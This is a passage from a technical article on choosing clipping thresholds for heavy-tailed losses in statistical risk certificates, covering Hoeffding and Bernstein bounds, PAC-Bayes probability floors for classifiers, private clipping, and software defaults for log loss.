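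For log loss, the risk left out can be bounded if the model's probabilities are correct. A loss above t then means that an outcome with a probability below e^(−t) occurred. In a yes-or-no forecast, at most one of the two outcomes can be that improbable once t exceeds 0.69, so the chance of a loss above t is less than e^(−t). The tail is therefore at most exponential with scale 1, and a cap of 10 leaves out less than 0.000045. But this argument assumes that the model is right about rare events, which is usually one of the things the test is meant to find out.

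Larger records from the same source can also help. An insurer with ten million past claims has probably seen one-in-a-million events, which a test on 10,000 cases would almost certainly miss. The records can still miss rarer events, and using them assumes that the future will resemble the past. Importance weights, covered in a later section, are unusual because a team can sometimes measure how much weight the cap leaves out.

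### Looking for signs that the assumption fails

Data can contradict a moment assumption but cannot confirm it. One test applies Markov's inequality to the squared loss. If the second moment is at most 4, a loss of 900 or more has a probability of at most 4/810,000, so a sample of 10,000 cases has less than a 5% chance of containing one. A single such loss is good evidence against the assumption. The test is lenient, and a loss of 500 would pass it.

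The team can also check the shape of the tail by computing the average excess over a series of rising thresholds. For an exponential tail this average stays level, whereas for the loss with tail t^(−1.5) it is 20 above a threshold of 10 and 200 above a threshold of 100. A plot of the fraction of cases above t, with both axes logarithmic, is nearly a straight line if the tail is a power of 1/t, and a slope of −2 or shallower suggests an infinite second moment. The team can also recompute the mean square as the sample grows. It settles down if the second moment is finite, but in the heavy-tailed example it grows roughly with the cube root of n, so a hundred times as many cases give a value nearly five times as large. All these checks have few data points at the far end of the tail, and Tukey's example of the trimmed Cauchy distribution shows that a tail can change shape beyond the range a sample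 reaches.

Searching outside the sample can reveal more of the risk that the cap leaves out. A team that suspects unit errors can give the model a few records with the wrong units and measure the loss. With log loss, the team doesn't need to know the outcomes, because the smallest probability the model gives any possible outcome determines the largest possible loss on that record. If a classifier gives some class a probability of 10⁻¹² on an ordinary unlabelled input, its loss on that input could reach 27.6.

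## Setting the threshold

Raising the threshold B increases the margin for the capped risk R_B and lowers the bound on the left-out risk T_B. The best B minimises the sum of the margin and the bound, so it depends on the tail of the loss and on the inequality the team uses for the capped part.

### Balancing the two terms

Suppose the team has its usual 10,000 cases, δ = 0.05, and good reason to believe that the second moment of the loss is at most 4. Hoeffding's margin is then 0.0122 × B, and the bound m_2/(4B) on the left-out risk is 1/B. The total to add to the clipped sample mean is

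0.0122 × B + 1/B.

This sum is smallest when its two terms are equal, at B = 1/√0.0122 ≈ 9. Each term is then 0.11 and the total is 0.22.

In general, the best cap is √(m_2/(4h)) and the total is √(m_2 × h), where h = √(log(1/δ)/(2n)) is the margin per unit of range. Since h shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/2), the total shrinks only in proportion to n^(−1/4), so halving the total takes sixteen times as many cases. With a million cases, the best cap is about 29 and the total is still 0.07.

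Setting B to half or twice its best value raises the total by only a quarter, from 0.22 to 0.28. Underestimating the second moment is more serious. If m_2 is really 40, a cap of 9 can remove 1.1 from the mean loss, ten times what the certificate allows for.

### Bernstein's inequality

Hoeffding's inequality must hold for every loss between 0 and B, including the most variable one, which is 0 in half the cases and B in the other half. For B = 100, that loss has a second moment of 5,000. If the second moment is at most 4, the clipped loss can equal 100 in at most 4 cases out of 10,000, so it varies much less than its range allows.

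Bernstein's inequality, which dates from the 1920s, takes account of this. If the clipped losses lie between 0 and B and their variance is at most v, then with probability at least 1 − δ

R_B ≤ r_B + √( 2v log(1/δ) / n ) + B log(1/δ) / (3n),

where r_B is the clipped sample mean. The variance of the clipped loss is at most its second moment, and clipping can only lower that, so the team can use v = 4. The square root is then 0.049 for any cap. The last term is 0.0001 × B, which is less than a hundredth of Hoeffding's 0.0122 × B.

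| Cap B | Bound on T_B | Hoeffding margin | Total with Hoeffding | Bernstein margin | Total with Bernstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.061 | 0.26 | 0.049 | 0.25 |
| 9 | 0.111 | 0.110 | 0.22 | 0.050 | 0.16 |
| 30 | 0.033 | 0.367 | 0.40 | 0.052 | 0.085 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 1.22 | 1.23 | 0.059 | 0.069 |
| 300 | 0.003 | 3.67 | 3.68 | 0.079 | 0.082 |

With Bernstein's inequality, the best cap B is about 100, and the total is about 0.07. Hoeffding's inequality needs a million cases to reach the same total. The best cap is higher with Bernstein's inequality because each unit of range adds much less to the total, so raising B is worthwhile until the left-out risk is also very small.

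The best cap is √(3 m_2 n / (4 log(1/δ))), which grows like √n. At that cap the total is about 2√(m_2 log(1/δ)/n), so halving it takes only four times as many cases.

Bernstein's inequality makes the certificate depend more heavily on the assumed second moment. If the assumption is false, only the bound on T_B fails with Hoeffding's inequality, but with Bernstein's inequality and v = 4 taken from the assumption, the bound on R_B can fail too. The empirical Bernstein inequality mentioned in the first section avoids this by using the variance of the clipped sample, but its range term is about twelve times larger. If the sample variance is 4, the best cap is about 29 and the total is 0.13.

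When the second moment really is at most 4, a fixed model needs no cap at all. A certificate fails only when the sample mean falls too far below the risk, and for a nonnegative loss a few huge values cannot cause that, because they raise the sample mean. Maurer (2003), in *A bound on the deviation probability for sums of non-negative random variables*, bounds the probability of exactly this kind of error. The proof uses the fact that e^(−x) ≤ 1 − x + x²/2 for x ≥ 0. For any t > 0, the expected value of e^(−tL) is therefore at most exp(−tR + t²m_2/2). Markov's inequality, with the best choice of t, then gives

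R ≤ r + √( 2 m_2 log(1/δ) / n )

with probability at least 1 − δ, where r is the ordinary sample mean. The team's margin is 0.049. A cap would add the 1/B term and lower the sample mean by at most 1/B on average, so it would not help.

For a fixed model, capping still separates the test result for R_B from the team's assumption about T_B, so a reader who rejects the assumption can use the result. It also works when the loss has an infinite second moment.

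### Rates for heavier and lighter tails

If the team has a bound on the p-th moment of the loss, the risk left out by capping at B is at most on the order of 1/B^(p−1). The cap that minimizes the sum of this bound and Hoeffding's margin grows like n^(1/(2p)), and the sum shrinks like n^(−(p−1)/(2p)).

If the loss L has a finite p-th moment m_p for some p between 1 and 2, its variance may be infinite. Clipping the loss at B makes the variance at most m_p × B^(2−p), because min(L, B)² is never more than L^p × B^(2−p). If B grows like n^(1/p), the clipping bias and both terms of Bernstein's inequality shrink like n^(−(p−1)/p). For p above 2, the variance term shrinks most slowly, like n^(−1/2).

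| Finite moment p | Total with Hoeffding | Total with Bernstein |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | n^(−1/6) | n^(−1/3) |
| 2 | n^(−1/4) | n^(−1/2) |
| 3 | n^(−1/3) | n^(−1/2) |
| 4 | n^(−3/8) | n^(−1/2) |

If P(L > t) is at most C × t^(−α), the same rates hold with α in place of p. For a loss with P(L > t) = t^(−1.5) and risk 3, a cap of B leaves out 2/√B of the risk. With 10,000 cases, Hoeffding's inequality gives a best cap of about 19 and a total of 0.69 for the left-out risk plus the sampling margin, while Bernstein's gives about 215 and 0.34. *Semiparametric Exponential Families for Heavy-Tailed Data* (2013) finds the same rate as Bernstein's for the estimation error of the clipped mean when the variance is infinite. With this tail, the best threshold grows like n^(2/3) and the typical error shrinks like n^(−1/3).

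### The threshold in PAC-Bayes bounds

Alquier's PAC-Bayes bounds set the threshold at n/λ, and the user has to fix λ before seeing the data. The usual choice, λ = √n, gives the team a cap of √n = 100 regardless of how heavy the tail of the loss is. If the loss has finite moments only up to order 1.5, the term for the loss above the cap shrinks like n^(−1/4). Even if all moments are finite, the range term shrinks no faster than n^(−1/2).

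Alquier remarks in his tutorial that, for losses with only a few finite moments, the tail term dominates and slows the bound down. *A note on generalization bounds for losses with finite moments* disputes this and proposes

B = (m_p × n)^(1/p).

The range term, proportional to B/n, and the tail term, proportional to m_p/B^(p−1), then both shrink like n^(−(p−1)/p). This rate is n^(−1/2) for p = 2 and approaches 1/n as p grows. With m_2 = 4, the team's cap is 200. If the team also knew that the fourth moment was at most 1,000, the formula with p = 4 would give a cap of 56.

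These rates leave out an important factor. In its simplest form, with clipping, the bound is

R ≤ γ log(γ/(γ−1)) × r_B + γ × K × B/n + T_B,

where γ is any number above 1 and K is the complexity term, made up of the divergence between the learned and the fixed distribution plus about 8 for the team's confidence level. The factor on r_B is always above 1. For γ = 2 it is 1.39, and the bound then tends to 1.39 times the sample mean, however much data the team collects. A larger γ brings the factor closer to 1 but multiplies the range term.

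Suppose the divergence is 5, so K is 13, and the clipped sample mean is 0.30 at every cap the team considers. With the best γ for each cap, the bound is 0.89 at a cap of 200, 0.68 at √n = 100, and 0.49 at the best cap, about 14. *More PAC-Bayes bounds* shows why the lower cap does better. With a good γ, the margin for R_B is approximately √(2 r_B K B/n) + KB/n, and the square root dominates unless the sample loss is close to zero. If r_B stays near 0.30 while B grows like √n, the margin shrinks only like n^(−1/4). The best cap for this bound grows like n^(1/3), which makes the margin shrink like n^(−1/3). A team with a nonzero sample loss should therefore compute the bound for several caps in advance, using a guess for r_B, instead of relying on the formula.

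### Choosing the threshold after seeing the data

A team that looks at the losses, tries several caps and reports the one that gives the smallest certificate may overstate its confidence. If each of ten caps gives a bound that holds with 95% confidence, the chance that at least one bound fails can be as high as 50%, and the team may have picked one that fails.

For a fixed model and Hoeffding's margin, the problem disappears, thanks to the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality. This 1956 result, for which Pascal Massart found the best constant in 1990, limits the error of the whole empirical distribution at once. In its one-sided form, for δ up to one half, it states that with probability at least 1 − δ

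P(L > t) ≤ (fraction of the sample with a loss above t) + h, for every t,

where h = √(log(1/δ)/(2n)) is again 0.0122 for the team. The capped risk R_B is the area under P(L > t) from 0 to B, and the clipped sample mean r_B is the area under the sample fraction over the same range. Integrating both sides from 0 to B gives

R_B ≤ r_B + B × h, for every B.

This is exactly Hoeffding's bound, but it now holds for all caps at once, so the team may choose B after seeing every loss. If the team still assumes a second moment of at most 4, it can minimise r_B + 0.0122 × B + 1/B over B. At the best cap, the fraction of test cases above B plus 0.0122 equals 1/B². For instance, if one test case in 200 exceeds 7.6, the best cap is 7.6. The best cap is never above about 9, the value that minimises the last two terms, because lowering B also lowers r_B.

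If a team also uses the data to pick the best of M models, the bound still includes a log(M/δ) term for that choice, but the caps add nothing further.

Bernstein's inequality cannot be extended in this way without loosening the bound. To choose the cap from the data, the team can use part of the sample for that choice and the rest for the certificate. With 2,000 cases for the choice and 8,000 for the certificate, the best total rises from 0.069 to 0.077.

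The alternative is to fix a list of caps, or grid, in advance. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of M bounds fails is at most the sum of their failure probabilities, so the team replaces log(1/δ) with log(M/δ). A grid of ten caps raises this term from 3.0 to 5.3 and the total to 0.092, which has the same effect as discarding 43% of the sample. At much higher confidence, with δ of one in a million, ten caps have the same effect as discarding only 14%. The grid can also be coarse, because if each cap is twice the one before, some cap is within a factor of √2 of the best, and the terms that depend on B rise by at most 6%.

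In PAC-Bayes bounds, choosing B after seeing the data means choosing λ after seeing the data. *More PAC-Bayes bounds* reports that two papers on sub-Gaussian losses wrongly optimised λ for the observed data without accounting for that choice in their bounds. Infinitely many values of λ could turn out to be best, so a simple union bound over all of them would be useless. The article instead divides the possible outcomes into a finite number of groups by the size of the divergence, fixes a good λ for each group and takes a union bound over the groups. This adds a term of order log n or log log n to K.

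*A note on generalization bounds for losses with finite moments* uses the same technique to state a bound for all thresholds at once. In the example above, it would raise K from 13 to 19, compared with 15.3 for a grid of ten caps. The note derives this bound from one at a single threshold. The derivation works only for caps above that threshold, because the sample mean in the bound falls when the cap does, and so a guarantee at one cap does not imply the guarantee at a lower one. A team that wants to try lower caps should use a grid.

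### Winsorizing at a sample quantile

The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz bound holds for every B at once, so it also gives a guarantee for a winsorized mean, which has none on its own. If the team winsorizes at the 99th percentile of the test losses and that percentile is 6, the team can add 0.073 to the winsorized mean to get a valid 95% certificate for the risk capped at 6. The certificate has to include the cap of 6, because another sample would have given a different cap and so a certificate for a different quantity.

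A fixed percentile is a poor rule for heavy tails. In the heavy-tailed example, the 99th percentile is about 21.5, and capping there leaves out 14% of the risk no matter how many cases the team tests. With 10,000 cases, the best cap under Bernstein's inequality is about 215, and on average about three cases exceed it. With a million cases, the best cap is about 4,600, and again about three cases exceed it. So as the sample grows, the number of capped cases should stay roughly constant, while the percentage falls.

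Companies that run online experiments also have to choose a threshold. They compare the average of some measure, such as spending per user, between users who see a change and users who do not, and a few extreme users can dominate the averages. *Measuring Average Treatment Effect from Heavy-tailed Data* (2019) simulated such experiments at sizes from 1 million to 20 million to find the winsorizing percentile with the smallest mean squared error. The best percentile rose with the size of the experiment. At a fixed size of 5 million, it also varied with the true effect, which the simulations set between 1% and 6%. The paper recommends choosing the percentile when the experiment is set up, using a table of percentiles by sample size and effect size. The team has to guess the effect size to use the table, because the experiment has not yet measured it.

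Minimizing mean squared error and minimizing the certificate are different goals. *Robust Importance Sampling with Adaptive Winsorization* (2018) describes the threshold as trading higher bias for lower variance, and an estimate may have a low total error while being biased downwards. A certificate has to add the bias back in full, as a bound on T_B.

There are other ways to take limits from the data. *Non-asymptotic analysis and inference for an outlyingness induced winsorized mean* (2021) uses robust measures of location and scale to set lower and upper limits, so the number of points replaced can differ between the two ends. *Improved Concentration for Mean Estimators via Shrinkage* (2025) treats the winsorized mean as one of a family of estimators that pull distant points towards an initial estimate, such as the sample median. Such results can show that the error is about as small as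 it would be for normally distributed data with the same variance. To calculate a numerical error bound, the team still needs an upper bound on the variance.

### Choosing a clipping bound under differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's data can change a published result. To publish a sum of many people's vectors (lists of numbers, such as hours spent on each of thousands of games), a standard algorithm shortens every vector longer than C to length C, adds them up, and adds random noise in proportion to C. Raising C adds more noise and lowering it leaves out more of the sum, the same trade-off as for a certificate. The choice of C must also protect privacy, so the algorithm cannot simply compute the best value from the data.

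*Privately Clipping Heavy-Tailed Data* (Joseph and Kulesza, 2026) gives a method for choosing the clipping threshold C. At the best C, a small increase would reduce the squared error from clipping by as much as it would raise the variance of the noise. Checking this directly requires knowing how far the long vectors exceed C, and one person could make their own excess arbitrarily large. The method instead shrinks every vector longer than C to length one, adds up the results and takes the length of the sum, called the *residual coherence*. One person can change it by at most 2. It is large when many vectors are longer than C and point in similar directions. The method raises C in steps of 0.1% until the residual coherence falls below √(2d/ρ), with random noise added to the comparison. Here d is the number of entries in each vector, and ρ is the privacy parameter for the final sum, with smaller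 values giving stronger privacy.

When each person contributes a single nonnegative number, the residual coherence is the number of people above C. With ρ = 0.1, the value used in the experiments, the rule raises C until only about four or five people exceed it. This resembles the heavy-tail result above, where the best cap left about three cases uncovered at any sample size.

On ten datasets, mostly of internet activity, the method's mean squared error was between 1.02 and 1.32 times that of the best C, which Joseph and Kulesza computed without privacy. Clipping at a fixed percentile did well on some datasets and very badly on others. At the 99th percentile, the error ratio was 1.01 on Reddit comments and 137 on visits to places in Tokyo. The best C was at the 99th percentile for the Reddit data, near the median for music plays, and below the 1st percentile for the Tokyo visits, so no single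 percentile could work for all the datasets.

The method minimises the error of a sum over the people in the dataset, so it does not produce a risk certificate for new cases. Joseph and Kulesza prove that, if the excess length of a long vector is unrelated to its direction, the expected square of the residual coherence at the best C is close to the square of their threshold. They do not prove that the method's C is near the best one, and their datasets meet the condition only approximately. A team could still use the method's C as its cap B, since the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz bound allows any choice of B, but it would have to separately bound the risk that the cap leaves out.

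### How the threshold can flatter a result

Lowering B never increases the capped risk R_B, because it never increases min(L, B). Anyone who reports only a certificate for R_B can therefore make the certificate smaller by lowering the cap. Many PAC-Bayes bounds assume losses between 0 and 1, so users often divide the clipped loss by B. The reported quantity is then the expected value of min(L/B, 1), which never rises when B increases, so raising the cap can make it smaller.

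The heavy-tailed loss, whose risk is 3, shows both effects. The table uses 10,000 cases, Hoeffding's margin and a clipped sample mean equal to R_B.

| Cap B | Capped risk R_B | Certificate for R_B | Certificate divided by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| 10 | 2.37 | 2.49 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 2.80 | 4.02 | 0.040 |
| 1,000 | 2.94 | 15.2 | 0.015 |

Every figure in the table is correct for the capped loss. But the certificate of 1.01 is a third of the true risk, and a reader used to error rates may take 0.015 to mean that the model fails in 1.5% of cases. Multiplying by B gives the certificate in the original units, and at a cap of 1,000 that certificate is five times the true risk.

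The cap can also decide which of two models appears better. Suppose one model always has a loss of 0.5, while another has a loss of 0.2 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and a loss of 1,000 in the remaining case. Their risks are 0.5 and about 1.2. The second model has the lower capped risk under any cap between 0.2 and 300, so a team that clips at 10 would choose it even though its true risk is more than twice as high.

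A certificate should report B in the units of the loss and the reason for choosing it. One good reason is knowledge of the tail. For example, the team can state and justify its assumption that the second moment is at most 4, then show that a cap of 9 minimises the total bound under Hoeffding's inequality. The certificate should then include the bound on T_B, which removes the incentive to lower the cap.

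The other good reason for choosing a cap is the size of harm that matters. An insurer should cap at the most its policies pay, even if a lower cap would give a smaller bound. For log loss, a cap of 13.8 treats every probability below one in a million as equally bad. That may suit a decision that would be the same for all of them, but not a team that has to tell one-in-a-million events from one-in-a-billion events.

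The team should also report how many test cases exceeded the cap and the largest loss. For a fixed model, it can also publish r_B + 0.0122 × B as a curve over all values of B. The same 95% confidence holds for the whole curve at once, so a reader who thinks the team's cap is too low can read off the certificate at a higher cap.

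## Capping log loss in classifiers

For classifiers, people usually cap log loss by setting a probability floor, p_min. If the model gives the true label a probability below p_min, the scoring code uses p_min instead, so the loss cannot exceed B = log(1/p_min). A floor of 0.01 caps the loss at 4.6 nats, and a floor of 0.00001 caps it at 11.5. The floor changes only the scoring, so a certificate computed from the capped loss covers the capped risk R_B of the original classifier.

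### From a floor to a certificate

Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2020), in *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks*, use the floor to certify neural networks with a PAC-Bayes bound. They took the idea from a 2018 paper by Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy. The procedure has four steps:

1. Take the probability p that the network gives to the true label, and replace it with max(p, p_min).
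2. Compute the log loss −log max(p, p_min), which lies between 0 and log(1/p_min).
3. Divide by log(1/p_min), so that the result lies between 0 and 1.
4. Average the rescaled losses and apply the PAC-Bayes-kl bound.

The networks are randomized. Training produces a bell curve for each weight instead of a single value, and the network draws a fresh set of weights for every prediction. The fixed distribution with which the bound compares the learned one is called the *prior*, and it must not depend on the cases used for the certificate. With probability at least 1 − δ,

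kl(r ‖ R) ≤ ( D + log(2√n/δ) ) / n,

where r is the average rescaled loss on the n cases, R is its expected value on a new case, and D is the divergence between the learned distribution and the prior. The function on the left measures how far apart two numbers between 0 and 1 are:

kl(r ‖ R) = r log(r/R) + (1 − r) log((1 − r)/(1 − R)).

The certificate is the largest R that satisfies the inequality, which a computer finds numerically.

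This bound is much tighter than Hoeffding's when the loss is small compared with its range, as it is for a good classifier. For a single fixed model, log(1/δ) can replace the whole numerator. Suppose the team's classifier uses a probability floor of 0.00001 and has an average rescaled loss of 0.01 on 10,000 cases. Hoeffding's inequality gives a certificate of 0.0222, and the kl bound gives 0.0126. In nats, these certificates exceed the average loss by 0.14 and 0.03.

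### The MNIST experiment

Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, which has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. One of their networks was fully connected, with three layers and 600 units in each hidden layer. They trained an ordinary network on half of the training images and centred the prior on its weights. They then trained the randomized network from the prior on all 60,000 images, and computed the certificate on the 30,000 not used for the prior. The average over random weights has no exact formula, so they estimated it from 150,000 draws and added a margin for the estimation error. The certificate holds with 96.5% confidence.

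With p_min = 0.00001, their training objective based on a relaxed form of the kl bound gave these results:

| Network and prior | Certificate, rescaled loss | Same, in nats | Certificate, error rate | Test error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, prior at random weights | 0.2033 | 2.34 | 0.3155 | 0.0921 |
| Fully connected, learnt prior | 0.0146 | 0.17 | 0.0279 | 0.0202 |
| Convolutional, learnt prior | 0.0078 | 0.09 | 0.0155 | 0.0104 |

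The error rate is already between 0 and 1, so its certificate needs no cap. The floor affects that column only because it was part of the training loss.

Here too, dividing by the cap can make a poor result look good. A classifier that gives each of the ten digits a probability of 0.1 has a log loss of log 10, or 2.30 nats, which rescales to exactly 0.2. The certificate of 0.2033 in the first row is therefore worse than the loss from uniform guessing. The error certificate in the same row is informative, since guessing is wrong 90% of the time.

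Rescaling also means that log loss no longer bounds the error rate. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues justify training on log loss partly because 1 − p is never more than −log p. A classifier that picked its label at random according to its own probabilities would therefore have an error rate no higher than its log loss in nats. The floor preserves this bound, but dividing by 11.5 does not. The certificate of 0.17 nats limits that error rate to 17%. The rescaled figure of 0.0146 does not limit it, and is lower than the 0.0202 that the network scored on the test images.

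Most of the improvement between the first two rows comes from the learnt prior. Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2021), in *Learning PAC-Bayes Priors for Probabilistic Neural Networks*, repeated the method on six datasets and varied the share of the training data used for the prior. On MNIST, with a smaller network, the error certificate was 0.321 with no data in the prior, 0.082 with 10% and 0.030 with 50%. But on Spambase, a set of 4,601 emails, the certificate worsened from 0.127 with half of the training data in the prior to 0.182 with 90%, which left only about 370 emails to compute it on.

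The learnt prior accounts for so much of the final network's accuracy that the result resembles an ordinary test on held-out data. In the second row of the table, the network at the centre of the prior already had a test error of 0.0202, the same as the final randomized network.

Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues found that a floor of 0.00001 performed well, and that floors above 0.01 distorted the loss and raised the training loss. Part of that rise may come from the rescaling, which divides the loss by 4.6 at a floor of 0.01 and by 11.5 at a floor of 0.00001, so the same loss in nats is 2.5 times as large after rescaling at the higher floor. The training objective combines the rescaled loss with a complexity penalty, so lowering the floor shrinks the rescaled loss and gives the penalty more relative weight.

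### Certificates from 2025 and 2026

García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025), in *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates*, deliberately avoid learnt priors. They argue that on harder tasks such priors reduce the method to a train–test split, because the learned distribution hardly moves away from the prior. They work instead on the bound and the training objective. One of their new formulas, with K for the right-hand side of the kl bound, is

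R ≤ r + K + √(2rK).

It is simple enough to minimize directly during training. They also show how to train on the kl bound itself by computing how the numerical solution R changes with the weights.

On MNIST, with the same type and size of fully connected network and a prior at random weights, their objectives gave certificates of 0.165 to 0.171 on the rescaled log loss and 0.335 to 0.425 on the error rate. The log loss certificates cannot be converted to nats because the paper does not state p_min. A certificate of 0.165 would be 1.9 nats if p_min were 0.00001, and 0.76 nats if it were 0.01.

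When they retuned the objectives for the error rate and adjusted the weight of the complexity penalty, all three reached 0.315. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues had already reported 0.3155 for a comparable network, so five years of work on the bound brought almost no gain on this benchmark. García-Pérez and colleagues did make progress on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They certified error rates of about 0.74 to 0.76 for small convolutional networks, compared with 0.9 for guessing. They describe these as the first informative PAC-Bayes certificates for neural networks on CIFAR-10, leaving aside those with learnt priors.

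In *Bound to Disagree*, Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) certify an ordinary network with fixed weights, the kind most people deploy. They train a second network that is easy to certify, bound its risk, and then bound the average difference between the two networks' losses on held-out cases. With a cap of 9.21 nats and 99% confidence, their best certificates for log loss are 0.0744 nats on MNIST and 0.6858 nats on CIFAR-10. They keep the loss finite by mixing a small uniform share into the network's probabilities, which the next section covers.

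The best results come from surrogates trained on a random part of the data and tested on the rest, so they too depend on held-out cases. Other surrogates did much worse. On CIFAR-10, one method that picks its own training examples gave a certificate of 7.49 nats, more than three times the loss of uniform guessing.

Raising the probability floor lowers the cap on log loss, which never raises the capped risk. The 0.09 nats certified for the convolutional network in the table above, at a floor of 0.00001, therefore still holds at a floor of 0.0001. A certificate at 0.0001 may not hold at 0.00001, so readers need to know both floors to compare two log-loss certificates.

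### Floored probabilities add up to more than one

A classifier's probabilities add up to 1. Raising the small ones to p_min without lowering the others makes the total exceed 1 by up to about K × p_min for K classes, so the result is no longer a valid probability distribution.

To turn the floored numbers into a genuine forecast, one has to divide them by their total S. This adds log S to the loss on every outcome. The floored loss thus understates the loss of the corresponding real forecast by log S, which is at most

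log(1 + K × p_min).

Every forecast distribution has a loss at least log S above the floored loss on some outcome. Otherwise, each of its probabilities would exceed the floored value divided by S, and they would add up to more than 1.

With ten classes and a floor of 0.00001, the gap is at most 0.0001 nats, which is negligible next to a certificate of 0.17. With a thousand classes it is at most 0.01. GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so with the same floor the gap can be as large as 0.41 nats. The gap approaches this limit when the model gives nearly all the probability to one token and less than the floor to each of the others, which is common in the middle of a word. Researchers often report *perplexity*, the exponential of the average log loss, and a gap of 0.41 in that average makes perplexity a third too low.

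A team could keep the gap small by lowering the floor to 10⁻⁹, but this raises the cap to 20.7 nats. Mixing the forecast with the uniform distribution avoids the gap at any floor, because the mixture is itself a probability distribution.

### A reward for reporting zero

Log loss is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that a forecaster minimizes expected loss by reporting the true probabilities. The floored loss is not proper.

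Suppose an event has a true chance of 0.005, the floor is 0.01, and the forecaster reports a chance p for the event and 1 − p for its absence.

| Reported chance | Expected floored loss | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0230 | infinite |
| 0.005 (the truth) | 0.0280 | 0.0315 |
| 0.01 | 0.0330 | 0.0330 |

If the event happens, all three reports have a loss of 4.6 nats under the floor. If it does not happen, a report of 0 has no loss, while the honest report has a loss of 0.005. The forecaster therefore lowers their expected loss by reporting 0, the only one of the three reports that can have infinite log loss without the floor.

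The incentive to report 0 extends to some events whose true chance is above the floor. With a floor of 0.01, reporting 0 is the best strategy for any event with a true chance below about 0.027. At a true chance of 0.02, reporting 0 gives an expected loss of 0.092, while reporting 0.02 gives 0.098. For small floors, the threshold is close to e × p_min, or about 2.7 times the floor.

A false report can lower the expected floored loss by at most log(1 + K × p_min), the same limit as for the gap in the previous subsection. The floored numbers divided by their sum S are a valid forecast, so their expected log loss cannot be lower than that of the truth. With ten classes and a floor of 0.00001, the limit is too small to influence training, and a softmax never outputs exactly zero anyway. With a floor of 0.01, the limit is 0.095 nats, more than half of the 0.17 that Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues certified.

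In two-class problems, the code can remove the reward for reporting 0 by also replacing any probability above 1 − p_min with 1 − p_min. Reports of 0, 0.005 and 0.01 then all have an expected loss of 0.0330, so the forecaster also has no reason to distinguish a chance of 0.005 from one in a million.

### No training signal from the worst errors

Networks learn by adjusting their weights according to the gradient, which measures how the loss changes as each weight changes. For log loss, the gradient with respect to the true label's logit is p − 1, where p is the probability the network assigns to that label. This gradient is close to −1 when p is close to 0, so it is largest in magnitude for the examples the network gets most wrong.

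When p is below the floor, the loss is constant and the gradient is zero. With p_min = 0.00001, an example with p = 0.00002 produces a gradient at almost full strength, while one with p = 0.000001 produces none. The network can improve on an example below the floor only as a side effect of learning from others.

Two things kept the missing gradient below the floor from doing damage on MNIST. An untrained network gives each of the ten digits a probability of around 0.1, ten thousand times the floor, so few examples start below it. The weights are also random, so an example below the floor for one draw may be above it for another, and the gradient averages over draws. These safeguards may fail in other settings. With 1,000 classes and a floor of 0.01, an untrained network gives most labels a probability of about 0.001, so most examples would have no gradient from the start. With K classes,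 the floor should therefore be far below 1/K.

A simple remedy is to train on the ordinary log loss and use the floor only when computing the certificate. This is valid because the PAC-Bayes-kl bound holds for all learned distributions at once, whatever objective produced them. However, training then no longer minimizes the certificate directly.

Sometimes ignoring large errors is the purpose. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Learning with Non-Convex Truncated Losses by SGD*, study regression with corrupted labels or heavy-tailed noise, where one absurd value can drag the whole model towards it. They replace the loss x with a function that flattens as x grows, which they call truncation. One of their examples is

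α × log(1 + x/α),

where a larger α means less flattening. A loss equal to α counts as 0.69α and pulls on the weights half as hard as it would without the change. A loss of 10α counts as 2.4α and pulls a eleventh as hard. The pull thus fades gradually, whereas a probability floor cuts it off at a point. This function still has no upper limit, so Hoeffding's inequality doesn't apply to it. Another of their examples becomes constant at α/3 once the loss reaches α, which makes it a true cap.

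Xu and colleagues prove a result about the original loss, not the flattened one. Their measure is the excess risk, the expected loss of the trained model minus that of the best model in the class. They assume that the second moment of the loss is at most σ² for every model in the class. The bound on the excess risk is then a sampling term plus

2Mσ²/α,

where M is a constant that depends on the flattening function (one half for the logarithm above). This has the same form as the bound m_2/(4B) on the left-out risk, with α in the place of B. For losses with a limited slope, such as absolute error, and predictions in a bounded range, setting α to at least the order of √n makes the whole bound shrink like 1/√n. For squared error they get nearly the same rate if the labels have a finite fourth moment.

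The guarantee extends to the original loss because α grows with the data. A fixed floor of 0.00001 leaves out the same risk no matter how many cases there are. For log loss with 10,000 cases, the √n rule gives a cap on the order of 100 nats, or a floor of about 10⁻⁴⁴. That is practically no floor, so the result doesn't support the floors in common use.

The result's constants are also not explicit enough for a team to calculate a number, and the result applies only to the model that exactly minimizes the flattened training loss, which the usual training methods may not find. For linear models with squared error, Xu and colleagues separately analyse the approximate solutions that those methods find. They show that, within a certain range, stronger flattening can reduce the error.

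As with Winsor's outliers, whether to ignore an example depends on whether its label is wrong. The team can't tell that from the loss alone, so it has to look at the images below the floor.

### Software and forecasting platforms

Many teams clip log loss without having decided to. Until 2022, the log loss function in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, clipped every probability to between 10⁻¹⁵ and 1 − 10⁻¹⁵ by default. Users could change the limit with the eps setting. In single precision, which stores about seven significant digits, 1 − 10⁻¹⁵ rounds to 1, so the upper limit had no effect. Version 1.2 changed the default to the rounding precision of the number format, and version 1.5 removed the setting.

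PyTorch, a library that many researchers use to train networks, instead stops the logarithm from falling below −100 in its loss function for yes-or-no predictions.

As a result, an event to which a model gave probability zero has a loss that depends on the software:

| Software | Loss for an event given probability 0 | Added to the mean of 10,000 cases | Hoeffding margin at that cap |
|---|---|---|---|
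| scikit-learn, old default | 34.5 | 0.0035 | 0.42 |
| scikit-learn since 1.2, double precision | 36.0 | 0.0036 | 0.44 |
| scikit-learn since 1.2, single precision | 15.9 | 0.0016 | 0.20 |
| PyTorch, yes-or-no loss | 100 | 0.010 | 1.22 |

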